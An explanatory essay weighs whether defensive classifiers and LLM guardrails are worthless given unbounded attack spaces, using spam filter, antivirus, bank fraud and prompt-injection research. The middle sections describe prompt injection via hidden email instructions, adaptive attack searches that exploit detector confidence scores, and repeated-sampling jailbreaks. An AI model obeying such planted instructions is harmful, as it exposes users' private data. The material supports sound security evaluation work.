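# Whether an unbounded number of possible attacks makes a defensive classifier worthless

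## Detectors, their errors and the attackers who test them

A defensive classifier is a program that labels an input, an output or a transaction as an attack or as legitimate, so that its operator can block the attacks or send them for review. Spam filters, antivirus scanners and the fraud scores that banks attach to card payments are defensive classifiers. So are guardrails, newer programs that screen the inputs and outputs of a language model such as ChatGPT. "Detector" and "filter" are shorter names for the same thing.

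Security researchers disagree about how much detectors are worth. An attacker can word a message, pack a file or phrase a request in more ways than anyone could list, so the attack space, the set of all inputs an attacker could try, is effectively unbounded. Some researchers conclude that every detector will eventually miss an attack and is therefore not worth having. Others answer that filters have missed attacks for decades and have still prevented most of the harm. Much of the disagreement comes from interpreting a detector's error rate in two different ways.

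### A filter with a threshold

An email filter, for example, might give each message a score and block every message that scores above a set number, the threshold. The filter errs when it lets an attack through, which is a miss (or false negative), or when it flags legitimate mail, which is a false alarm (or false positive).

The two error rates have different denominators. *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a help page for the open-source spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, gives an example in which the filter misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages, a miss rate of 3%, and flags 2 of 1,500 legitimate ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is an attack, is 1,000 out of 2,500 in this test, or 40%. Neither error rate depends on the base rate, but the share of alarms that are false does, especially where attacks are rare.

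Anyone who runs the filter can move the threshold. Lowering it catches more spam and also catches more legitimate mail. In jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), one of the filter's developers published the results of a test at several settings:

| Threshold (points) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (default) | 0.06% | 1.49% |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% |
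| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% |

These figures describe the spam of their day, but the trade-off is general. It also gets worse as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 points to 4.0 stopped 261 more spam messages and caused 36 more false alarms, or roughly seven spam messages stopped for each added false alarm. Lowering it from 4.0 to 3.0 stopped another 771 and caused 186 more false alarms, or roughly four for each.

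The default threshold is 5.0, where misses are about 25 times as frequent as false alarms, because the developers consider a false alarm much more dangerous than a miss. A reader can delete a stray advertisement in a second but may never find a legitimate message that the filter hid. A filter can also use more than one threshold. The developer's own mail went into one folder if it scored 10 or more and into another if it scored between 5 and 9, since 88% of spam scored above 10 and almost no legitimate mail did.

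A miss rate is therefore not very informative by itself, since a classifier that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a language model that refuses every request is safe but useless.

### Random error and error under attack

The 1.49% in the table is an average over spam that people had already sent. A new message from the same pool has about a 1.49% chance of getting through. This evaluation was a static test, meaning that it used a fixed list of attacks collected in advance.

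An adaptive attacker observes how a defence responds and changes the next attempt accordingly, so their attempts are not a random sample of the messages used to test it. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the messages on a test list, and all the misses are of a single type that the filter never catches. An attacker who discovers that type and sends nothing else will get every message through, which raises the miss rate to 100% even though the filter hasn't changed. The 1% figure was correct, but only for the mix of past messages on the test list.

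The gap between the two figures in practice has to be measured, and most recent measurements come from language models. Two kinds of attack on these models need to be distinguished. One is the jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

A prompt injection turns an AI system against its user through instructions hidden in material the system reads, such as an email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example in which an email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. An assistant follows them when its user asks for a summary of the inbox.

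In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against these attacks, adapting their method to each one. Two of the defences, which add to or mark up the model's instructions, let through as little as 1% of the attacks on a static benchmark, but a search that adjusted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adaptive search beat three of the four prompt injection detectors tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

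In the detector tests, the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each try, which is more than most outsiders would see. The static figure counts prepared attacks, while the adaptive figure is taken at the end of a search, so part of the rise from 1% to 95% comes from trying many times. The two figures therefore don't show how much the odds of a single attempt changed.

The gap between fixed templates and adaptive searches remains on newer models, though both succeed less often. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of tries on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with about 47,000 tries on each model. Adaptive searches succeeded in 5 to 9% of cases.

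Part of the reason is the size of the attack space. Earlier research on image classifiers usually limited the attacker to small changes in a picture's pixels, so researchers had a bounded region that they could search and sometimes prove results about. Rando and colleagues observe that research on language models almost always leaves the space unbounded, because any text might draw out a forbidden answer. They also distinguish average-case vulnerability, where they accept that models may be improving, from worst-case security, where in 2025 they saw hardly any progress. A static test provides evidence about average-case vulnerability but very little about worst-case security.

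### How repeated tries add up

Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from persistence. Let p be the chance that one try gets past the detector. A try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, the probability that at least one try succeeds is just under 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 99% for 459. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, use the same formula for the chance that an attacker breaches a computer system. They trace their model to work at the RAND Corporation around 1951 on attack units trying to get through a target's defences. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply the formula to language models and note that it need not hold for adaptive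 attacks or for requests of unequal difficulty.

The result assumes that the tries are independent, that p is the same every time, and that a failed try has no consequences for the attacker. All three assumptions can be false, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

Whether repeated attempts are independent depends on the system. A simple email filter gives the same message the same score every time, so an attacker whose message is blocked has to try a different one. Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can get a different answer. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, repeating each one word for word a hundred times. Their main evaluator was another language model following a published scoring scheme. When each request was made once, it counted none of the answers as harmful,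 but over a hundred repetitions, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A cruder evaluator, which only checked for missing refusal phrases, put the figure at 100%. The 50% may also be somewhat too high, since the main evaluator had a hundred chances to make a mistake on each request, but a single refusal was still weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

An adaptive attacker's tries aren't independent either, because the attacker learns from each failure. Later tries are therefore more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so using the first try's p in the formula underestimates the danger.

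The assumption that p is constant fails less obviously, and it can make the formula far too pessimistic. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an adaptive attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries in each. (An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled most of the requests, as it does when certain safety filters fire.) With a filter for prompt injections switched on, 2.05% of all tries succeeded. If every try had that chance of success, the attacker should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios (98%). Anthropic reports that it broke 18. It broke some of those repeatedly and never broke the other 22.

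Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this unevenness in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They let the chance of success per try vary between harmful requests and describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that have still not succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula.

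With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance of success per try is about 9%. If every request had that chance, 49 tries would break 99% of them. With the uneven spread, 100 tries break about 74%, and breaking 99% takes about 370,000, because the easy requests break almost at once and the hard ones take very many tries. When Feng and colleagues fitted their curve to 100 real tries per request and used it to predict the result of 1,000, they were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive baseline.

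The risk to a defender depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs one particular answer may have picked a hard request and may never get it, but one who is content with any success will drift towards easier requests, so the average success rate understates their chances.

The value of p depends on both the detector and the attacker. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its attacker for longer and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, against the same model with the same filter. The share of successful tries rose from 2.05% to 12.80%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 18 to 36. Anthropic describes both tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker could practise on the scenarios used in the test, which real attackers usually can't do.

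The third assumption fails because real attackers also run a growing risk of discovery with each attempt. The formula includes no risk or expense for any attempt, even the 459th. An attacker who loses an account after the fifth blocked message, or who pays for each attempt, may never get close to 459.

As the number of tries n grows without limit, the formula's probability of at least one success approaches 1 for any miss rate p above zero, so a detector that cuts p from 1% to 0.1% only delays the attacker's success. When n is limited, that delay can matter. An attacker needs about 4.6/p tries for a 99% chance of success, so the better detector raises the number from 459 to 4,603, and many attackers would give up somewhere in between. The formula can't show which case applies. Whether a detector is worthless depends on the attacker, the people affected and the alternative to using it. The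 same miss rate matters differently to a spammer with a million addresses to reach than to someone who needs one answer from a language model and has a month to get it. It also matters differently to the owner of an inbox than to a stranger who would be harmed if that answer got out. A filter that looks poor compared with a perfect one may still look good compared with no filter.

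## The case that endless possible attacks make a detector worthless

Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who runs contests in which people try to break language models, is one of the bluntest critics of detectors. His first contest, HackAPrompt, collected more than 600,000 attacks. Security companies now sell guardrails to businesses that run chatbots or AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email). In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff advises those businesses not to buy guardrails. He made the same case in a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*. Like the guardrail companies, he has a financial interest in the question, because he sells a course on AI security.

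His reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. Every possible prompt could be an attack, and a model such as GPT-5 accepts about 10^1,000,000 of them, a one followed by a million zeros.
2. Nobody can test more than a vanishing fraction of that number.
3. A vendor's claim to catch 99% of attacks therefore means little, because the test behind it was tiny and the remaining 1% is still practically infinite.
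4. Vendors usually test on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, which makes a guardrail look better than it is.
5. Anyone determined enough to trick the model will get past the guardrail too.
6. Companies that buy a guardrail become overconfident about their security.

He concludes that guardrails don't protect their buyers, and he said in the interview that he wouldn't deploy one.

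Schulhoff makes two arguments here without separating them. The first is that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test. The second is that attackers look for whatever the detector misses and learn as they go. The first is more striking, but it adds very little to the case.

### How the million zeros arise

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Schulhoff doesn't show his calculation, but round numbers reproduce it. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a prompt can hold 200,000 of them, each position offers 100,000 choices, and the number of different full-length prompts is

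100,000^200,000 = (10^5)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000.

Counting all the shorter prompts as well adds only about 0.001%.

Schulhoff assumes that a tester needs a tenth of a second per prompt and can run 100 prompts at once, or 1,000 a second. At that rate, a tester who had started at the Big Bang would by now have tried about 4 × 10^20 prompts, which is a 21-digit number, while the number of possible prompts has a million digits.

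The argument can be made with a far smaller number. A prompt of only 16 tokens, a short sentence, can take 10^80 forms, which is Schulhoff's figure for the number of atoms in the universe. The number with a million zeros also overstates how many attacks there are, since almost all the sequences it counts are gibberish that would do nothing. But the attacks alone are still too many to list. If an attacker has one page of text that works and can swap each of 300 words for a synonym without spoiling it, that page has 2^300 versions, or about 2 × 10^90.

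### Why the count settles so little

In the interview, Schulhoff said that the number of attacks used to test a vendor's claim of 99% is "not statistically significant" next to such a total. This is a mistake, because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Suppose a tester picked 1,000 attacks at random from all those that a guardrail would ever face, and the guardrail caught 990. The true catch rate would very probably be within about 0.6 percentage points of 99%, whether the guardrail faced a million attacks or 10^1,000,000. Vendors' tests are unreliable because they use attacks from old lists, not a random sample of future ones.

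An endless supply of inputs doesn't guarantee even one miss, although 1% of an enormous number is still enormous. A program that checks whether a whole number is even by looking at its last digit is right for every whole number, and there are infinitely many of them. Nobody needs to test it on them all, because evenness has a short, exact definition that the program applies.

Attacks on language models have no such definition at present. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody can express safety as a formal objective, because whether an answer is harmful depends on context and is partly a matter of opinion. A request to forward last month's invoices is ordinary when it comes from the owner of the inbox and an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. Developers therefore train guardrails on examples, and these guardrails can fail on inputs that don't resemble the examples. That is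 a good reason to expect misses, and some computer scientists have even tried to prove that misses are unavoidable. But this reason depends on the missing definition, so it would still apply if there were far fewer possible attacks.

The existence of a successful attack also doesn't make a system insecure. A common type of encryption key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker could in principle try them all and be certain to unlock the message, but the key is safe because there are so many to try. At a trillion guesses a second, trying half of them would take about 5 × 10^18 years, roughly 400 million times the age of the universe.

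It is also safe because a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right one. If a faulty lock displayed how many of the 128 digits were correct after each guess, an attacker could change one digit at a time, keep every change that raised the count, and have the whole key after about 130 guesses. The lock would no longer be secure, even though the number of possible keys hadn't changed.

So a huge space of possible inputs can favour either side. How easily an attacker finds a miss depends on how common misses are among the inputs the attacker would think to try, and on how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt. The 10^1,000,000 figure doesn't measure either.

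### What adaptive attackers achieved

The best evidence for Schulhoff's conclusion comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. This evidence does not depend on the number of possible attacks. Most of the paper's fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Schulhoff was one of the others. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference on computer security.

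The paper covers four kinds of defence. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some screen its inputs with a separate detector, and some run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The developers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against one model trained to resist prompt injections, 2% of attacks succeeded on a static benchmark and 96% succeeded under an adaptive search.

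People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and together they beat all of them. On 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% within 800 tries, while at least one person succeeded in each. But hundreds of people could work on a scenario, while the search got one run. The best single contestant who tried all 29 broke 75% of them.

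The results for the four detectors are the most relevant to Schulhoff's claim. In the runs below, each detector screened what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read while the model worked as a simulated office assistant. The medians cover only the scenarios in which the search found a successful attack.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
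|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search got past it in 71% of scenarios, typically within about 50 tries. The two detectors that withstood the search longest also kept the assistant from doing nearly half of its useful work, so a business would probably have to make them less strict. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small advantage would remain if that happened.

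The detectors still raised the typical number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46, and PIGuard blocked the search completely in 29% of the scenarios. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. PromptGuard made no difference, and the success rate was slightly higher with Protect AI's detector, at 81%. The search could also use each detector's confidence score to refine its attacks, though the contestants succeeded without the scores.

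Schulhoff said in the interview that people broke all the defences in "maybe like 10 to 30 attempts". That may be fair for skilled contestants on the easier challenges, but the overall success rates were often much lower. When PromptGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, only about 1% of submissions succeeded. The contest results don't establish how much the detector contributed to that low rate. On five of the six models paired with PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often with the detector than without it. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they attacked.

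The paper also doesn't go as far as Schulhoff's conclusion, even though he is one of its authors. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and they explicitly set aside how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is nowhere near as secure as an encryption key. They found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem either. But they call detectors "useful—but limited", because a detector is easy to install and blocks some unsophisticated attackers.

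Whether an attacker who needs 46 tries rather than 13 will bother is a separate question. Schulhoff cites his contestants' persistence as evidence that guardrails don't deter people, but people who enter a contest to break guardrails for money are the least likely to give up.

### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reaches a similar verdict without relying on the number of prompts. People often tell him that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile, because no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) replies that some are, citing the fix for SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site's database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately,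 so the database never treats the text as a command. If a programmer forgets to use one, fixing the mistake restores complete protection. Willison argues that if the fix were only 99% effective, nothing people do online with such databases would be safe.

A parameterized query works on an unlimited number of inputs, as the even-number rule does. It isn't a detector, because it works without determining whether a visitor's text is an attack.

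Willison has held this view since 2022. ArnoldIT's *Let Technology Solve the Problem* (2022) quotes him as writing that attackers will find a 1% gap because "that's what they do". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he writes that catching 95% of attacks, as some vendors advertise, is a failing grade in web security. After seeing the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, he wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that he still didn't expect reliable defences any time soon.

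Willison is right that an average over old attacks is no guide to what a motivated person will find. But his example of SQL injection favours his argument, because it has an easy and complete fix, so nobody needs to settle for 99%. No comparable fix exists for an assistant that must read strangers' emails and act on them. The owner of such an assistant can run it with a detector, run it without one, or restrict what it can do. Willison prefers the restrictions, and if they are tight enough, a detector may add little. But if the owner won't accept them, a detector that stops 99% of the attacks people actually send is better than none.

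So Willison's failing grade is best read as a judgement about what a system's owner can rely on. A detector that a skilled attacker can beat is a poor reason to leave valuable data exposed, but it may still be worth using. Willison seems to allow for something like this. When OpenAI said that it would monitor the users of its Atlas browser for new attacks and block them quickly, he liked the idea "a lot", because a successful attack would then work only for a short time. He was more worried when OpenAI described overlapping defences, which he thought could give people a false sense of security.

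*The Economist* suggested in September 2025 that builders of AI systems should think in terms of tolerances and redundancy, as Victorian engineers did to build safely with materials they couldn't be sure of, and Willison (2025) mostly agreed. The analogy is limited because those engineers didn't face an enemy searching for the exact load that would break a beam, as attackers search for inputs that a classifier will miss.

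Willison (2026) has since accepted that the AI companies' training now makes such attacks much harder. In 2026 a developer, Fernando Irarrázaval, invited people to email his AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of written rules against following instructions in emails. Willison still advises against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage (Willison, 2026).

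The arithmetic supports both parts of that opinion. If the 6,000 attempts had been independent random draws from all the attacks such people would send, the success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But we could not use that figure to estimate the success rate of a better attacker with a different method.

### Patching a bug and patching a brain

Schulhoff says that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He thinks a programmer who fixes an ordinary software bug can be 99.99% sure that it is gone, while someone who tries to fix the same sort of problem in an AI model can be 99.99% sure that it is still there.

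The percentages are rhetorical, but they reflect a real difference. An ordinary bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines corrects the program's behaviour on every input that reaches them. A model has no line of code for "obeys instructions in emails". Its developer can train it on a successful attack, and it will then probably resist that attack and similar ones, but nobody can predict how far the improvement will extend. A detector built from a neural network has the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues found it in all three defences they tested that relied on training against known attacks.

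Schulhoff's example is Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Its maker, Perplexity, twice announced a fix for a prompt injection, and both times the problem was still there. Nicholas Carlini, one of Schulhoff's co-authors, said in remarks quoted by Willison (2024) that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on one small problem, getting a classifier to label slightly altered images correctly, and had made very little progress. He added that there are "a million and one ways" to rephrase a question that a language model has refused.

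Still, developers may be able to train a model to resist attacks even if they can't patch it. Schulhoff said in December 2025 that nobody had made meaningful progress against jailbreaks and prompt injections in the previous couple of years, but results from 2026 make that hard to defend. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a benchmark on which attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models barely improved, with a rate of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a veteran writer on security, thinks preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

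Those specific cases can differ greatly, even for one model. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The safeguards lowered the success rate, but they would still have been no use to an owner who needed certainty.

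Schulhoff's contrast therefore holds for whether a developer can be certain a fix worked, but not for how much a fix can help. A developer who fixes a database query knows the hole is closed, while one who retrains a model or a detector can't rule out another attack but can make attacks several times rarer.

### Overconfident buyers and buyers with little to fear

A guardrail that performs badly wastes money, but it is harmful only if buyers behave differently because they have it. This is why Schulhoff's premise about overconfidence matters. He describes a typical sale, though he admits that his account is partly speculative. A security company runs automated attacks on a customer's chatbot and finds that they work, as they do on every current model. The alarmed customer buys a guardrail and feels safe. If the customer then connects the chatbot to records it would otherwise have kept separate,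 the guardrail has left the customer worse off.

Schulhoff's evidence for this is anecdotal. People in the industry have told him about misleading tests and products that barely work outside English. Lenny Rachitsky, who interviewed him, mentioned a researcher who got an attack past AI agents from the software company ServiceNow while their prompt-injection protection was switched on. These stories show that some products perform worse than advertised, but not how many buyers take greater risks as a result. Vendors could also reduce buyers' overconfidence by publishing adaptive test results, without anyone having to give up the guardrail.

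Schulhoff is much less worried about most businesses than his article's title suggests. He thinks attacks on the model won't be a concern in "99% of cases". A customer-service chatbot that can't take actions or reach private data poses little risk. Someone who tricks it into producing hate speech could have got the same text from a public chatbot, and the company suffers some embarrassment at most. He is equally unworried about agents that run code in an isolated environment, and about systems that search a company's documents, provided each user can reach only the documents they are entitled to see.

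This is a different reason for calling a guardrail worthless, because even a perfect guardrail on a harmless chatbot would prevent almost no damage, however many attacks are possible. The reasoning doesn't apply to the companies that build the models, because a user they refuse may not be able to get the answer elsewhere. Schulhoff accepts this and says that only those companies can prevent their models from producing dangerous information.

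He thinks the real danger is in agents that read text from strangers and can also act, such as an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, and he recommends limiting their permissions. He also thinks agents are much harder to defend than chatbots that must refuse to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, but an email assistant has to send messages when its user asks and refuse when a stranger has planted the request, and the two requests may be almost identical. Rando and colleagues mention a similar view among researchers, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than altered images because the developer only has to prevent a behaviour, whatever the context.

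Schulhoff said repeatedly in the interview that guardrails don't work, but he also gave an example of one that has helped. Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models using "constitutional classifiers", detectors that it trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Schulhoff pointed to these classifiers and said that it had become much harder to get information about such weapons out of Claude, though he estimated that a person could still do it in under an hour.

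## The case from spam filters, antivirus and fraud scoring

Email providers, antivirus companies and banks have dealt for decades with the problem Schulhoff describes. A thief with stolen card details, for example, can try any shop, amount and time of day. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that perfect virus detection is impossible. Filters in all three fields miss attacks every day, and companies still pay to run them.

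Defenders of imperfect detectors take their best argument from this record. They judge a filter by the harm it prevents, minus the cost of running it and the trouble its false alarms cause. By this measure, a missed attack does not cancel the benefit of the attacks the filter stopped, so a filter can be worth running even with a miss rate that Willison would call a failing grade.

### Gmail's remaining 0.1%

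According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, malware (malicious software) and phishing (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to get a password or money). It blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute.

Ten million a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that is 99.9% of the total, the other 0.1% comes to about 14 million messages that reach an inbox every day. Anyone who wants to show that the filter is failing can quote that number. But Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in December 2024, as Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported for Google. For the average user, the filter therefore blocks about six spam messages a day and lets one through roughly every 170 days. With the same volume of spam, worse filters would give these results:

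| Share of spam caught | Spam reaching the average inbox in a year |
|---|---|
| None (no filter) | about 2,100 |
| 90% | about 210 |
| 99% | about 21 |
| 99.9% | about 2 |

Most of the benefit comes between the first row of the table and the second. A filter that misses one message in ten would be poor by today's standards, but it would still spare the average user 1,900 messages a year. The table probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because it holds the volume of spam constant. Spammers earn so little per message that they have to send enormous numbers, and they may send more because filters stop so many.

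Two misses a year is also an average across people who face very different risks. At the same rate, a company with 10,000 inboxes would receive nearly 60 missed messages a day, and a criminal who wants to get into its network may need only one employee to click. A filter can also block 99.9% of all unwanted mail without blocking 99.9% of each kind. If carefully targeted phishing made up less than 0.1% of the total, the filter could miss every one of those messages and still reach 99.9%. Google offers a separate protection programme for the accounts most at risk of targeted attacks, which suggests that the ordinary filter isn't enough for them.

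The 99.9% rate is Google's own, and the company hasn't published the denominator, which makes the rate hard to reconcile with another of its claims. Wen wrote that a new language model trained on spam, phishing and malware "blocks 20% more spam than before". A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam couldn't stop 20% more of the same spam, because only 0.1% was left. The two percentages must refer to different pools of messages or different parts of the filter, and an outsider can't tell which. Google also gives no false-alarm rate beside the 99.9%. The per-user arithmetic is still useful because a large error in the rate wouldn't change the conclusion. If the true catch rate were 99%, the average user would get about 21 spam messages a year, and most people would still want the filter.

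A Gmail failure in January 2026 gave users a partial idea of email without a filter. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) describes about five hours on 24 January in which Gmail put promotional mail in people's main inboxes and attached security warnings to messages from senders they knew. Users were complaining within hours. TechRepublic calls this a complete breakdown of Gmail's spam protection but reports no flood of malicious mail. If Gmail had also stopped blocking spam, about 3 billion extra messages would have arrived in those five hours, or slightly more than one per user. The incident therefore mainly shows the effects of unreliable sorting and many false alarms. The false alarms were also harmful, because a warning on a friend's message leaves the reader unsure what any warning means.

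### Antivirus in the laboratory and at home

Outside researchers have measured how well antivirus programs perform. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial modelled on the clinical trials used to test drugs. From November 2011 to February 2012, 50 people recruited through a Montreal university used identical Windows laptops in their everyday lives, with a Trend Micro antivirus product running. Once a month, the researchers checked each laptop with several diagnostic programs for anything the product had missed. Trend Micro paid for part of the study.

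The product caught 95 separate threats on 19 of the laptops. The researchers found 20 more that it had missed, on 10 laptops, so its catch rate was 95 out of 115, or 83%. Two commercial laboratories that tested the same product over the same period reported 98% and 99%. Its miss rate was therefore 17% in people's homes, compared with 1 or 2% in the laboratory.

Part of this gap depends on what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted software and seven were adware. Nearly all were browser toolbars and similar add-ons that changed home pages, redirected searches or showed advertisements, and people had installed them without realising it. Laboratories tend to leave out doubtful cases. AV-Comparatives, which produced the 98% figure, now discards "grey" files and sites from its tests (*Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026*, 2026). Without the 12 items of unwanted software,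 the product's catch rate in the field rises to 92%. That is still worse than the laboratory results, but the figure is rough because one laptop accounted for 28 of the 95 detections.

Every laptop in the trial had antivirus, so the trial couldn't directly measure how many infections the product prevented. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues estimate that one in three newly installed machines would have been infected within four months without it, since the product caught something on 38% of them. This assumes that the files it caught would otherwise have infected the machines, but some might never have been opened.

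Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool allows a more direct comparison because it checks millions of Windows machines for malware, including those whose antivirus is switched off or out of date. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a study by Blackbird and others that used these records to examine how a machine's state of protection affects its infection rate. Lalonde Lévesque and other researchers also compared antivirus products on millions of systems and found that performance varied significantly with the user, the environment and the type of malware. No single catch rate therefore describes a product, even before an attacker adapts to it. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of antivirus from that of users' habits, because people who let their antivirus lapse may also ignore software updates and download pirated films.

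In a smaller 2009 comparison with the same weakness, the security company SurfRight scanned the machines of 107,435 people over 55 days and found infections on 32% of those with antivirus and 46% of those without. The infection rate was about 30% lower with antivirus, a much smaller difference than a buyer would expect from a 98% catch rate. As Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues point out, many of these people probably ran the scan because they already suspected an infection, so both percentages are likely to be too high for the general public.

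The antivirus evidence is therefore weaker than its laboratory scores, but it still favours having the product. Over four months, the 50 users in Montreal avoided up to 95 infections and got 20, of which 19 were mostly a nuisance. The worst was a fake antivirus program that shut down everything on the laptop except the web browser and asked for payment details. The user became suspicious and contacted the researchers.

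Laboratories have since made their tests more realistic and now take false alarms into account. The latest results, in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), cover 20 products for home users. Seven earned the highest award, including Microsoft Defender, and the laboratory adjusted the awards of products that raised many false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) notes that "no product is immune" to them.

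AV-Comparatives' test for February and March used about 200 live malicious web addresses. A product that blocked all 200 could still miss up to about 1.5% of the pool they came from, at 95% confidence. AV-Comparatives warns that a perfect score covers only the widespread samples in the test and doesn't mean a product will protect against everything on the web.

### A 30% miss rate that pays

Banks catch a much smaller share of attacks than Gmail or an antivirus program does, and their results are the best evidence that a filter can be worth having even if it misses many attacks. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, adds up what its members stopped and lost in 2025. The totals below are for unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for example with stolen card details.

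| Type of payment | Stopped | Lost | Share stopped, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333m | £595m | 69% |
| Online, mobile and telephone banking | £240m | £104m | 70% |
| Cheques | £107m | £4m | 96% |
| All | £1.68bn | £703m | 70% |

Let A be the value of the fraud that criminals attempt in a year and m the share of it that gets through. Without any defences, the loss is A. With them, it is mA, plus the running costs C and the cost of false alarms F, such as staff time and customers who take their business elsewhere. The defences pay for themselves when

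C + F < (1 − m)A.

For British banks in 2025, A was about £2.38 billion and m about 30%, so the right-hand side is £1.68 billion. The banks could have spent anything up to that amount and still saved money. UK Finance publishes neither C nor F, so the size of the surplus isn't public. If each wrongly blocked payment cost a bank £5, and running costs are ignored, it would take 336 million false alarms a year to use up the £1.68 billion, or about five for every person in the country.

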